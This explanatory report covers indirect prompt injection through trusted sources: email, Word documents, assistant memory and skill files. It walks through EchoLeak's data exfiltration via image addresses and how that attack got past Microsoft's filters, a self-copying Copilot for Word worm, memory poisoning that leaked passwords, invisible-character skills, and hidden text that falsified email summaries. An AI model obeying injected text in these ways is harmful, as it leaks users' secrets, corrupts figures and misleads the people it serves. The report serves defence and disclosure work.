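# Indirect prompt injection through data sources that users and operators already trust

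## How text from a trusted source becomes an instruction

Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which someone changes what a language model assistant does by placing instructions in content it reads for someone else. The attacker needs no access to the assistant and can put the instructions in an email, a comment or a shared document. If the assistant can only talk, the damage is a wrong or slanted answer. If it is an agent, meaning a language model that can carry out a task by calling tools, such as those for reading files or sending mail, it can be made to pay the wrong account or exfiltrate private data, which means sending it to someone who should not have it.

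Injected text can arrive just as easily through the mail system, file store, project tracker or data feed that a company uses all day and has good reason to rely on as through a disreputable website. The reputation of those services helps very little because of what a model receives when it starts work.

### How an assistant assembles its context

A model's context is all the text it receives at one time: instructions, conversation, retrieved documents and tool results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes step by step how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, assembles its context. The program around the model first builds a list of the system instructions, definitions of the available tools, a message about the agent's permissions, notes on the user's working environment and, last, the user's request. Each message has a role, and the roles have an order of priority: system,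 developer, user, assistant.

OpenAI's server then turns the list into a single prompt and the prompt into tokens, integers that each stand for a piece of text. The model either produces a final reply or requests a tool call, for instance to open a file. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times for one request.

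Each new prompt begins with the entire previous prompt, so a document that a tool fetched at the third step is still in the context at the thirtieth, when the agent may be about to send something. The next request in the same conversation also includes this history, until the conversation grows so long that the program replaces the history with a condensed version.

Developers train models to treat the roles as a boundary between the people who may give orders and the material the agent only has to read. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), for example, has its Claude models treat instructions inside a shared email as information. But a role is just more text in the same sequence, and its effect depends on what the model learned to do with it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking largely by how a passage sounds,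 and tend to go by that over the role label when the two conflict.

### What a database has and a model lacks

Programmers have already solved a similar problem with databases. Suppose a web page lets staff look up a supplier by name. A careless programmer might build it by pasting whatever the user types into a command in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A user who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then get the database to run it, and may be able to read or change everything in the database.

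Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer writes the command with an empty slot for the name and passes the name to the database separately. The database treats anything in the slot as a value, however it is worded, and never as a command. If a visitor types SQL into the box, the database searches for a supplier with that text as its name and returns no results.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned security professionals against treating the two attacks as alike. He pointed out that a language model has no equivalent of the slot that a parameterised SQL query reserves for data. The model only predicts the next token from the tokens before it. Developers can train the model to favour their instructions, mark outside text as data, or put a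 detector in front of the model. These measures make attacks harder, but they all try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not inherently make one.

David C therefore doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, and proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges gets to act on their behalf. The classical kind can be fixed, but with a language model, on this view, designers can only reduce the risk and limit what a successful attack achieves. If the remaining risk is too high, they should not use a model for the job.

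This pessimism about the model doesn't rule out boundaries that ordinary software enforces around it, such as separating the component that plans actions from the one that reads outside text. Within the context, however, nothing separates instructions from data the way a database engine does.

### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In the early cases, the attacker was the user, who typed text into a chatbot to get around its restrictions or extract its hidden instructions. This is called direct prompt injection. Its victim, if there is one, is the operator, the company or person who builds and configures a product on top of a model.

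Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that someone other than the user could take control of what a model did by putting text in material it retrieved. Chatbots had just begun to search the web and read the page open in the user's browser. The group demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications of their own. They called it indirect prompt injection and compared processing untrusted text to running untrusted code.

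Greshake and colleagues outlined much of what came later. They wrote that an attacker can leave text on a web page or in a code repository and wait for a model to retrieve it, email the text to an assistant that handles incoming mail, or trick users into copying and pasting it themselves. Their list also included personal documents. They singled out assistants that read mail, have access to private data and can send mail as targets that might be attacked without any human participation.

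A more exact statement came later, from Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. Write I for the instructions in the context, T for data that a tool or service generates itself, U for data that outsiders can write, and A for the attacker's addition. An injected instruction has succeeded when

LLM(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ LLM(I + A, (T, U)).

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker's text reaches the model as part of the outside data. The attack works when the model's output is almost the same as it would be if that text were part of the instructions. Parameterised queries prevent the equivalent attack on a database by construction, because the database never treats a value as part of the command.

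### The same words as data and as a command

Removing every sentence that gives an order from the text a model retrieves does not solve the problem, because the same sentence can be content in one task and a legitimate command in another. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with the line "Send the completed report to the address below." When the user only wants a summary of the document, the agent may mention this sentence in it but should not send a report anywhere. If a user asks the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the sentence is a legitimate command, and an agent that only mentions it has not done the task.

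The document is identical in both cases, so you can't tell them apart by inspecting it alone. Telling them apart requires knowing what the user asked for and what the operator's rules are. Chang and colleagues therefore classify attacks along nine dimensions, considering the injected instruction together with the user's task and the system around it.

Users often give a document authority over what an agent does. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu et al., 2026) uses the example of someone who tells an agent to follow a recipe. The user has then authorized the recipe's steps, but only within the scope of what they delegated. People rarely spell out that scope. Someone who says "do what the document asks" has presumably agreed to let the agent send one report but not the folder it came from, though the request doesn't specify this. The agent has to infer the limit,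 and an attacker can write instructions that go just beyond it.

Outside text can also do harm without containing an instruction. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that reviews scientific papers and reads, inside a submission, that leading experts consider the work the best in its field. This claim may make the review more favorable. They require a sound agent to make the same decision whenever someone adds material that does not change the correct answer. An agent could resist injection and still fail this broader requirement badly.

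### Three meanings of "trusted"

A trusted source here is one that users or operators rely on without checking each item that comes from it. In ordinary speech, "trusted" can mean that the service is reputable (the mail provider does not tamper with messages, the file store does not lose or alter files), that the user knows the sender, or that somebody has checked this particular item and found nothing wrong with it. A firm that "trusts its email" usually means that its mail provider is reputable, and it knows some of the senders, but it connects an assistant to the inbox as though somebody had checked every message.

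The attack can work even when the service behaves as intended. Choi and colleagues assume that the agent, its tools and the outside services all work faithfully, and that the attacker can only write content that those services host, such as review comments or emails.

Channel reliability is how sure one can be of who wrote an item and that nobody else altered it in transit. It differs from content safety, which is how sure one can be that the item contains no instructions that could misdirect the model. In an inbox, for example, confirming who wrote an email and that it arrived unaltered does little to establish that it contains no such instructions.

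Mail systems have a well-developed way to check where a message comes from. The current standard is *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, eds., 2026), published by the IETF, the internet's technical standards body. DMARC builds on two older checks. With SPF, the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) lists the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending side attaches a cryptographic signature. A message passes DMARC if it passes at least one of these checks and the domain that passed matches the domain in the author's address. Strict matching requires the two domains to be identical, while relaxed matching only requires them to belong to the same organisation.

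A DMARC pass is good evidence about the author's domain, but not about anything else. IETF's *DMARCbis* (2022), a draft of the same standard, specifies that authentication carries no stated or implied judgment on the message or the domain's owner. A stranger can register a domain in the morning, set up its records correctly and email the accounts department that afternoon, and the message will pass whatever it contains.

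Knowing who sent a message gives only limited protection. A colleague may forward a stranger's message, so that the stranger's words arrive under the colleague's name. The colleague may also be the attacker, or may have lost control of the account. Chang et al. add that even when a system's policy labels a source as trusted, the label neither guarantees that the content is harmless nor authorises every instruction in it.

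Of the three checks, only the item check addresses content safety directly, but it depends on the reviewer seeing everything the model will receive. A mail program or browser may display only part of it, so even a careful reviewer can approve a message without having read all of it.

The mail service supplies an email's sender field and the writer supplies the subject and body, so one email mixes reliable data with data that anyone could have written. Both reach the model as text in the same context, so the difference in reliability can be lost between the tool and the model. Choi and colleagues tested attacks that disguise outside text as reliable data. Against strong defences, these attacks succeeded in up to 50% of runs, compared with at most 0.7% for ordinary injected instructions.

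### An accounts assistant

A small British importer might use an AI assistant in its accounts department. The assistant reads emails from suppliers, a shared folder of company policies and a currency-rate feed, and it can send emails and prepare payments. All three sources are trusted because the firm relies on them without checking each item.

A clerk types a request to prepare the payment for this week's invoice from the Danish timber supplier, work out the cost in pounds, and tell the supplier when to expect the money. The table traces this request when no attack is under way and marks where text from outside the firm can enter the context.

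| Step | Text that joins the context | Where an outsider's words can enter |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant starts up | The operator's instructions and tool definitions | Nowhere, if the operator wrote them all |
| The clerk makes the request | The request | In anything the clerk pastes from elsewhere |
| The assistant searches the mailbox | Sender addresses and subject lines of matching mail | In every subject line, including those of strangers whose mail happens to match |
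| It opens the invoice | The message, its attachment and any earlier messages below it | Throughout |
| It looks up the payment rules | A document from the policy folder | In passages that staff copied from outside, and in edits by any outsider with access |
| It fetches the exchange rate | A number, with whatever notes the feed includes | In the notes; hardly at all if only the number gets through |
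| It prepares the payment | A confirmation from the payment system | In the invoice reference, which the supplier chose |
| It writes to the supplier | A notice that the mail has gone | Nowhere, until the supplier replies |

The mailbox search is easy to overlook. The clerk asked about one supplier, but the search may return mail from anyone whose message contains the search terms, and the subject lines enter the context before the assistant opens any messages. The payment confirmation comes from the firm's own system, but it also brings some of the supplier's text back into the context.

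The firm cannot simply keep the supplier's words away from the assistant, because the invoice contains the amount, the due date and the account number, along with a legitimate request for payment. The clerk wants the assistant to act on that request, much like the user who wanted the completed report sent. But the clerk has not authorized the assistant to act on anything else a supplier might write, such as a request for copies of other suppliers' invoices or a change to the payment rules.

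A check on which tools the assistant uses would not catch a fraud here, because the assistant is supposed to prepare a payment. Chang and colleagues point out that checks on tool names and the order of actions have this limit in general, since the payment call can be exactly the expected one and the money can still go to an account that nobody approved.

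## The inbox: EchoLeak and phishing mail written for assistants

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research group at the security company Aim Security, privately warned Microsoft that an outsider could steal a company's internal data by sending one email to an employee. The flaw was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that works across Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. Aim Labs named it EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) disclosed the attack for Aim Labs. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) then reconstructed it step by step, mostly from Aim's account.

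### From the mailbox to the outgoing request

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the emails and files the employee can open. The passages it retrieves go into the context with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. Emails from strangers are in the same mailbox, so the search can return them alongside internal documents.

Reddy and Gujral describe this sequence:

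1. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains only text, with no malware for a mail filter to find.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot about something internal, such as a project. Copilot retrieves the attacker's email along with the company's own material.
3. The model follows the instructions in the email. It takes sensitive details from the context and writes them into a web address, which it puts in its answer as the location of an image.
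4. The program that displays the answer tries to load the image. The sensitive details are part of the address it requests, so they reach a server that the attacker controls.

Aim Labs called this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to click anything. In a simpler version, Copilot's answer contained a link, and the data left the company only if the employee clicked it. Using an image instead removed that step. The employee must still use Copilot, but Reddy and Gujral assume only an occasional ordinary question, a safe assumption about anyone who has the product. The email's instructions also kept Copilot from citing the email as a source. The employee would have seen an ordinary answer with, at most, a broken image.

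Copilot's file permissions worked throughout, so it opened only files the employee was entitled to open. But nothing limited whose text could influence what Copilot did with those files. Aim Labs calls this an "LLM scope violation". TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers' complaint that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data.

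Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", saw EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already known from a dozen products. He uses "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Copilot could not send email on its own, but it could send data out by displaying an answer.

### Why the protections failed

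Microsoft had anticipated attacks of this kind, and EchoLeak had to get past three separate protections.

| Protection | Purpose | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that screened incoming text | To catch text written to instruct the assistant | The email read like a business request to its human recipient |
| A filter that removed outside links from answers | To keep an answer from carrying data out | The filter recognised one way of writing a link and missed another |
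| A list of approved domains for images | To keep the display from contacting unknown servers | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch an outside address on request |

The link filter and the domain list failed because of ordinary software mistakes, which programmers can find and correct. The Teams service was a classic confused deputy, a privileged program that made a request for a stranger who could not have made it directly, and this flaw is also fixable. The classifier's task was harder because business email is full of requests to compile files and pass on information. When an attacker writes in the same style, a classifier that looks only at the email has little evidence to tell the attack from ordinary mail.

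Microsoft began work on a fix in the spring and deployed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Its advisory and Aim's disclosure followed on 11 June. According to TechRepublic, Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and classed it as "AI command injection".

Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft, among other changes, removed the problematic style of link and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside communications away from Copilot in some settings. Removing the links and images blocks a particular route for sending data out. Keeping outside communications away from Copilot addresses the mixing of outside and inside text that made the attack possible, but it also makes Copilot less useful, because employees need some of the information in outside mail.

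Reddy and Gujral think a strict partition between outside and internal text could have blocked EchoLeak. One way to build it, they suggest, is to wrap outside text in markers and tell the model not to follow any instructions between them. This would probably help, but it still relies on the model to follow the label, and Ye and colleagues found that when a passage's label and style conflict, models tend to go by the style.

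No customer is known to have lost data. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak in a real attack, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports the company's assurance that attackers did not access sensitive user data. Microsoft was better placed to know than its customers because the outgoing requests passed through one of its own services, where it could presumably look for traces. The only sign a victim would have seen was the broken image.

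Reddy and Gujral nevertheless call EchoLeak the first known case of someone "weaponizing" prompt injection to steal data from a production system. The researchers successfully demonstrated the attack on a real product, which is different from stealing data. The same is true of ShadowLeak, a flaw disclosed in September 2025. Darktrace, a security company, describes it as a way to extract personal data through a ChatGPT agent with access to the user's email. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

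### False summaries

An assistant that can only summarise mail can still do damage if someone acts on the summary. Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought* covered a demonstration in which hidden text in an email put false warnings into Google Gemini's summaries. Google said it had seen no sign of real attackers doing this. *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, March 2026) reported a similar result from the security firm Permiso, with phishing-style alerts and Microsoft Copilot.

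The subject returned to the news that August. ClawBeat's *Hidden Prompts Trick AI Into False Email Summaries* (2026), a digest of a Dark Reading article from 25 August, wrongly presents the technique as new. The most useful evidence from this coverage is a laboratory test at the security company Forcepoint, which Gibney describes in full in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*.

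Gibney built a small add-in for Outlook that sent each email to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, with only an instruction to summarise it. He prepared two emails that looked almost identical on screen. One contained hidden text, so the reader saw 537 characters while the model received 1,009. Gibney decided in advance what would count as success, then ran each email through the summariser ten times.

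All ten summaries of the altered email gave a false invoice amount of €46,200, more than five times the real one, and a false date and time. None gave the real deadline or named the real contact. The ten summaries of the clean email got all of this right. Nothing in the false summaries suggested that the email contained conflicting information, so a reader who relied on one would have had no reason to open the original.

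The ten-out-of-ten result is less alarming than it sounds because Gibney set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness in its choice of words, to zero. The ten runs were therefore close to one run repeated. He tested a single message on a single model and deliberately left out every recommended safeguard, calling this setup the most vulnerable way to build such a system. The test shows that a false summary can look entirely normal, but not how often a commercial assistant would produce one.

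The obvious remedy is to give the model only the text the reader can see. *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) quotes the software developer Apollo Raines, who wants every vendor to strip out hidden content but expects each new encoding trick to create another vulnerability.

A second Forcepoint test points to a larger gap in this remedy. Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, reported in September that a forged email conversation with nothing hidden in it had misled a summariser. *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能* (三村, 2026), a Japanese report on the test, says that it covered six conditions and 60 runs, and that the emails contained no instructions to the AI either. False amounts and dates could still end up in the summary.

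Strictly speaking, an attack without instructions is not prompt injection. It is closer to Qu and colleagues' example of a reviewing agent, where a false, flattering claim alone changes the result. A forged thread can also fool a person who reads it, but that person might notice an odd address or a clumsy phrase that a summary is likely to leave out.

### What security firms have found in real mail

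Forcepoint and Aim Labs attacked systems they controlled, or the vendor learned of the attacks soon after. Evidence about criminals comes mostly from firms that filter other companies' email. These firms can see what an attacker sent, but they usually can't see what the recipient's assistant did with it.

For some time, the injected instructions found in phishing emails were mainly aimed at security scanners. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a message from 6 September 2025 that posed as a Booking.com invoice and contained hidden text telling a language model to classify it as benign. The aim was to get an ordinary phishing email past the filter so it would reach a person. As late as June 2026, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that such attempts made up almost all the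 prompt injection their firm, Sublime Security, was seeing in the wild.

In October 2026, two firms reported phishing emails written for both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the findings that Barracuda, an email security company, published on 7 October. The emails included a password-protected attachment, which security software has trouble inspecting, and gave the password in the message. Opening the attachment would have led to stolen credentials or malware. The emails also contained hidden instructions for the assistant to present them as legitimate or urgent. If an employee ignored the message, the assistant's summary might lead them back to it.

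Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a priority action to change a supplier's payment details. The accounts clerk at the small importer would then see the change as a recommendation from the firm's own assistant, with no sign that a stranger had written it.

Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and there is no figure for how many assistants followed the instructions or how many people then opened the attachment. Arntz points out that hidden text may not reach the model, depending on how each tool extracts and prepares an email, so some products may have discarded the instructions.

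OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) records a much larger Barracuda count, of emails that contained hidden, harmless text to confuse security filters. These emails did not need to instruct anyone's assistant. Microsoft security researchers Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026) report in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* that phishers now disguise words from mail filters with invisible characters, a technique popular for hiding instructions to AI models. A count of emails with hidden text is therefore a poor measure of prompt injection.

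In the second October report, published on 26 October, Sublime Security described an invoice fraud campaign whose emails contained injected instructions for email agents. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, adds that Sublime observed the campaign on 22 October. The senders impersonated a North American cybersecurity company and sent invoices for about $88,000, mostly to financial controllers. They also posed as the target company's co-founders or chief executives, offered a 10% discount that was about to expire, and included a made-up chain of earlier replies.

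This was a conventional fraud with extra text for any agent that read it. Adding the text takes the sender almost no effort, so its presence is weak evidence that it works. A loss to this campaign would also not prove that an assistant was at fault, since the same email might have persuaded the controller without an assistant's involvement.

### What a DMARC pass establishes

The usual sender authentication checks would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the attacker did not need to impersonate anyone and could have used their own domain with valid authentication records.

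SPF, DKIM and DMARC tie a message to a domain, so a message from a stranger who claims to write from the timber supplier's domain should fail these checks. A DKIM signature also normally covers the body, so a valid one shows that the signed text has not changed since signing. But if an attacker wrote the body, this only shows that the attacker's text is unchanged.

A DMARC pass also covers only the domain after the @ sign. It does not cover the display name beside the address, where a fraudster can type the name of a chief executive, or earlier messages quoted in the body, which are only text that the latest sender included. The forged conversations in Forcepoint's test and Sublime's campaign could both arrive in a properly authenticated email. So could a false sender line in the body, which a model may mistake for the real one.

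Mail systems combine authentication with reputation judgments, which can also mislead. The sample Barracuda analysed came from a public-sector domain and had the same mailbox as sender and recipient, so it looked like internal correspondence. Its spam score marked it as trusted. Mascellino's account does not establish whether the attackers forged the address or controlled the mailbox. In either case, the reputation the domain had earned with other mail helped the message pass reputation filters.

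### When the sender's account is compromised

If an attacker takes over the account of someone the recipient knows, the attacker's mail leaves from an authorised server with a valid signature and the right domain, so it passes every check. The checks are working correctly, but they authenticate only the domain and cannot identify who sent the message.

Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a controlled demonstration in which researchers started with one compromised employee account and used the victim's own Copilot to find sensitive information, pick targets and write convincing messages. From there they reached the chief executive's account and carried out a simulated $250,000 wire fraud. ThaiCERT's *AI-Linked Email Accounts Could Become a New Insider Threat in Organizations* notes that traditional security systems missed the activity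 because all the emails came from legitimate, authenticated accounts.

The attackers in the demonstration had the victim's access and gave Copilot its orders directly, so this was not indirect prompt injection. But they could just as easily have used the same account to email a colleague instructions for the colleague's assistant, and authentication would not help there either. A benchmark called ClawSafety has tested whether agents resist such instructions less when they come from a familiar sender.

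SME Channels' *AI-Powered Phishing and Stealth Email Attacks Surge Globally* cites Barracuda's estimate that 34% of companies have at least one account takeover a month. The importer also depends on the security of all its suppliers. Someone who gains control of the Danish timber supplier's mailbox can reply in a real conversation, beneath a real invoice, and the importer's mail server will correctly verify that the message came from the supplier's domain.

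## Shared documents, saved memory and skills: how outside text comes to be treated as internal

When a colleague drafts a report with an AI assistant, the report has only the colleague's name on it, even if the assistant copied part of the text from a stranger's file, whereas an email from the stranger would at least show the stranger's address. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) showed how an attacker could use this to pass instructions from one Word document to the next through Microsoft 365 Copilot. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, published the work on 28 July, while the attack still worked, and withheld the attack's exact wording.

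### From one Word document to the next

A user drafting or editing a document with Copilot in Word can give it other files as source material. The text of those files, including any text a reader can't see on the page, enters the context along with the user's request.

In Måløy's demonstration, hidden instructions in a source file made Copilot halve the financial figures in the report it was drafting and copy the instructions, still hidden, into the finished file. In his example, an employee downloads a market analysis from a reputable website, not knowing that someone has compromised the site, uses it for a financial report, and shares the report internally. When a colleague uses that report as a source for another, Copilot alters the figures in the new report too, and the colleague's file can then pass on the instructions. By then, the spread no longer depends on the website or the downloaded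 file.

Måløy calls this an AI worm, after the programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. An earlier experiment, Morris II, had spread self-copying prompts between email assistants. Måløy believes his is among the first public demonstrations of such a worm in a mainstream office suite.

Unlike an ordinary worm, the Copilot for Word worm can't spread by itself. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* explains that it spreads only when someone drafts or edits with Copilot while an affected file is in the context. The attacker doesn't need access to anyone's account, only a way to get a document to the victim. The victim doesn't have to attach the document, because Copilot can find an affected file on its own when it searches the user's OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage, for relevant material, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged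 researcher's Copilot for Word worm*.

How far such a chain would spread depends on how many new documents people draft from each document that carries the instructions, and how often Copilot copies the instructions into them. If people draft three documents from a typical report and Copilot copies the instructions into a fifth of them, each carrier produces 0.6 new carriers on average, and the chain dies out. At the same copying rate, a template that dozens of people reuse could keep the chain going for a long time.

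### What 144 days of coordination produced

Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on 6 March, with videos and the exact prompts. Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March and released a first mitigation on 3 April, as part of a new editing feature. On 9 April Måløy found that his original wording no longer worked but that a new prompt did, and Microsoft opened a second case.

The two sides had agreed on 90 days before publication and extended the period twice. Microsoft's second mitigation, on 14 July, was to upgrade the underlying model to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The next day Måløy reproduced the attack, including the copying, on GPT-5.6, the newest model at the time. He published two weeks later, arguing that organisations can't reduce their exposure to a risk they don't know about.

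The first fix stopped a particular prompt, but the attack still worked after the second. Reproducing the attack shows that it is still possible, not how often it works, so the newer models may well resist more attempts than the old one did. Greater resistance would help somewhat against a worm, which needs to succeed repeatedly, but much less against an attacker who wants to alter one report.

Måløy argues that better models won't solve the problem, because a model has to read a text to judge whether it is malicious, and by then the text is already influencing its judgment. A second model that screens text for the first would have the same weakness. This is a good argument against relying on a model's judgment alone, but it doesn't apply to ordinary software, which could, for instance, strip out hidden text before the model receives the file. An attack in visible text would still get through.

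According to The Next Web, Microsoft says its layered defence blocks malicious instructions "at multiple points", and advises customers to be careful with unknown content and to review what Copilot produces. Måløy gives similar advice. A careful reviewer could catch a halved figure by comparing the report with its sources, but would probably miss the hidden instructions that carry over into the next document.

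### A rule in Copilot's memory

Many assistants also have a memory, a store of facts and preferences that the software adds to later conversations. Microsoft added one to Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025 and turned it on by default. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a write-up by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes how a document could add entries to this memory.

The document was a biography of Albert Einstein with an instruction in the middle. When the user uploaded it and asked for a summary, Copilot produced a normal one and asked whether the information had been helpful. Whatever the user answered, Copilot saved a rule in its memory. In later conversations, Copilot followed the rule by leaking any password or other secret the user entered. It leaked them through the web address of content it displayed, much as in EchoLeak.

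Waiting for the user's answer made the attack more reliable. Rehberger has found that such a delay often gets past a model's guardrails and sometimes past security controls. For example, a control that checks for a recent sign of the user's consent may accept a "yes" to a harmless question.

The longer delay, between saving the rule and using it, matters more. In a new conversation, the Einstein document is no longer in the context, but the rule is, alongside the user's own preferences. The only visible sign that the rule had been saved was a small "Memory updated" note under the user's message. A user who missed the note would have kept the rule until they happened to look through their saved memories and delete it.

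Microsoft told Rehberger in December 2025 that it had fixed the memory flaws, and it closed the route for sending data out in March 2026. According to its documentation, changes to memory still left no entries in the audit log in April, so a company would have had trouble finding out which employees had a bad rule in their saved memory.

Other researchers have found ways to write to the same memory store. iTnews reports that in June 2026 Måløy disclosed that a malicious web page could make Copilot save a memory when the user asked for a summary, and that the memory then carried over between the user's web and work sessions. Microsoft fixed this for all customers. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covered another attack, by the security company Varonis, that also relied on poisoned memory. Microsoft has patched that too.

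Ordinary businesses already try to plant memories in users' AI assistants for advertising. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) examined 60 days of links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts written to do this, from 31 companies, including a security vendor. The companies hid the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in, including an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

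This text arrives as the user's own message, so it isn't quite the same as an instruction in a retrieved document, but the assistant still stores a preference that the user never expressed. Microsoft counted attempts and found that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. It also warns that an assistant that has learned to treat a website as authoritative may then also trust comments that strangers leave on it.

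### An altered security skill

A skill is a stored file of instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. A person reviewing such a file may miss malicious instructions, as Rehberger demonstrated in February 2026 in a case that Chang and colleagues analyse. He took a legitimate skill on security best practices from OpenAI's curated collection and added instructions in invisible characters. A person who opened the altered copy saw only the original text. When the user ran the skill in Anthropic's Claude, the model also received the added instructions, which directed it to run a command the attacker had chosen.

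This mismatch is easier to fix than the Word attack because a program can display or reject invisible characters, and the added instruction was in plain language once it was visible.

Skills have a second weakness that no display can fix, which is that they only work if the model follows them. Developers can train a model to treat an email as information, but even a model that ignores every command in a document has good reason to follow one in a skill its user installed. The ClawSafety benchmark has measured how often agents follow such commands.

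### The newsletter skill in Copilot Cowork

Heil (2026), in *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions*, reports on a conference demonstration in which the security firm Altered Security attacked Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that carries out tasks across a user's office software. The fictional victim, a chief financial officer, had a skill that summarised ten newsletters from her private Gmail account every morning.

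The newsletters were harmless, and the attacker instead phished the victim for login tokens, which eventually gave access to her OneDrive. Cowork loads its custom skills from files there, as PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* also describes, so the attacker could replace the skill file.

The new version still produced the morning summary, so the victim had no reason to suspect anything. It also had Cowork gather personal data and save it to her OneDrive, where the attacker could read it. The data included her home address, temporary work credentials and a credit card number from an old email. Heil explains that Cowork's guardrails did not trigger because the agent had only written to the user's own storage.

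An attacker who can change files in someone's OneDrive has already completed most of the attack, so this was primarily an account compromise and only secondarily an injection. The skill still gave the attacker a way into the Gmail account, which the stolen tokens did not open, because Cowork was connected to it. Heil also reports the speaker's caveats: the method worked for about two months, building a working skill took a lot of trial and error, and the attack combined known techniques instead of exploiting a new flaw.

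An attacker doesn't always need to steal an account. In PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the victim uploads a skill file that already contains the injection. Cowork can then send a message that, when opened, leaks download links for the victim's files.

### How text loses its origin

Outside text comes to be treated as internal when an agent takes in untrusted text and writes some of it to a place the system trusts, where a later session reads it as guidance. The Copilot memory case follows this sequence exactly. In the Word case, the trusted place is a colleague's report. In the two skill cases, the agent did not write the text, but the later session likewise had no reliable record of who did.

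| Case | Where the outside text entered | Who put it in the trusted place | What the later session did | What the clean-up requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | A source document | Copilot, while drafting | Altered more figures and copied the instructions again | Finding every document that anyone drafted from a carrier |
| Copilot memory | An uploaded biography | Copilot, after the user's reply | Leaked secrets that the user entered | Deleting the saved rule |
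| Altered skill | A copy of a legitimate skill | The user, by installing it | Loaded an order to run the attacker's command | Removing the installed copy |
| Cowork skill | The skill's file in OneDrive | The attacker, with stolen tokens | Collected personal data for the attacker | Restoring the file and revoking the tokens |

Deleting the original does not delete what an agent saved from it, because that text is stored separately. Removing the Einstein biography, for example, would have left the rule in place. Searching for the original wording may also fail, since an agent often saves a paraphrase. Unless the system has recorded the source of each memory and file, a company has to inspect them all or erase them all, including the legitimate ones.

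This can happen without hidden text. Suppose the clerk at the small importer asks the assistant to write a note on the Danish timber supplier's payment terms, based on a document from the supplier, and saves the note in the policy folder. If the document includes a statement that the supplier may change its bank details by email, the assistant will probably include it in the note. A month later, the assistant looks up the payment rules and finds the supplier's statement among the firm's own policies.

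Chang and colleagues point out that a defence restricting untrusted sources can stop an untrusted document from triggering a payment today, but still fail next week when the same instruction comes back from memory with a trusted label. They conclude that a system also needs controls on what the agent writes to memory and how it reuses that content.

Most of the nine benchmarks reviewed focus on attacks that don't change the agent's stored state. The two exceptions are Sleeper Memory, which tests persistent memory poisoning, and Trojan Hippo, which tests instructions that stay dormant until the user brings up a related subject in a later session. A low attack success rate on a general benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an assistant with memory is secure.

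### Checking what an agent stores

A system can inspect text before storing it, or record where the text came from and use that record later. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (June 2026) mostly describes inspection. Classifiers look for injected instructions and strip them out before Copilot saves anything, and another check compares each explicit memory write with what the user wanted. Copilot now also records memory updates in the customer's audit log.

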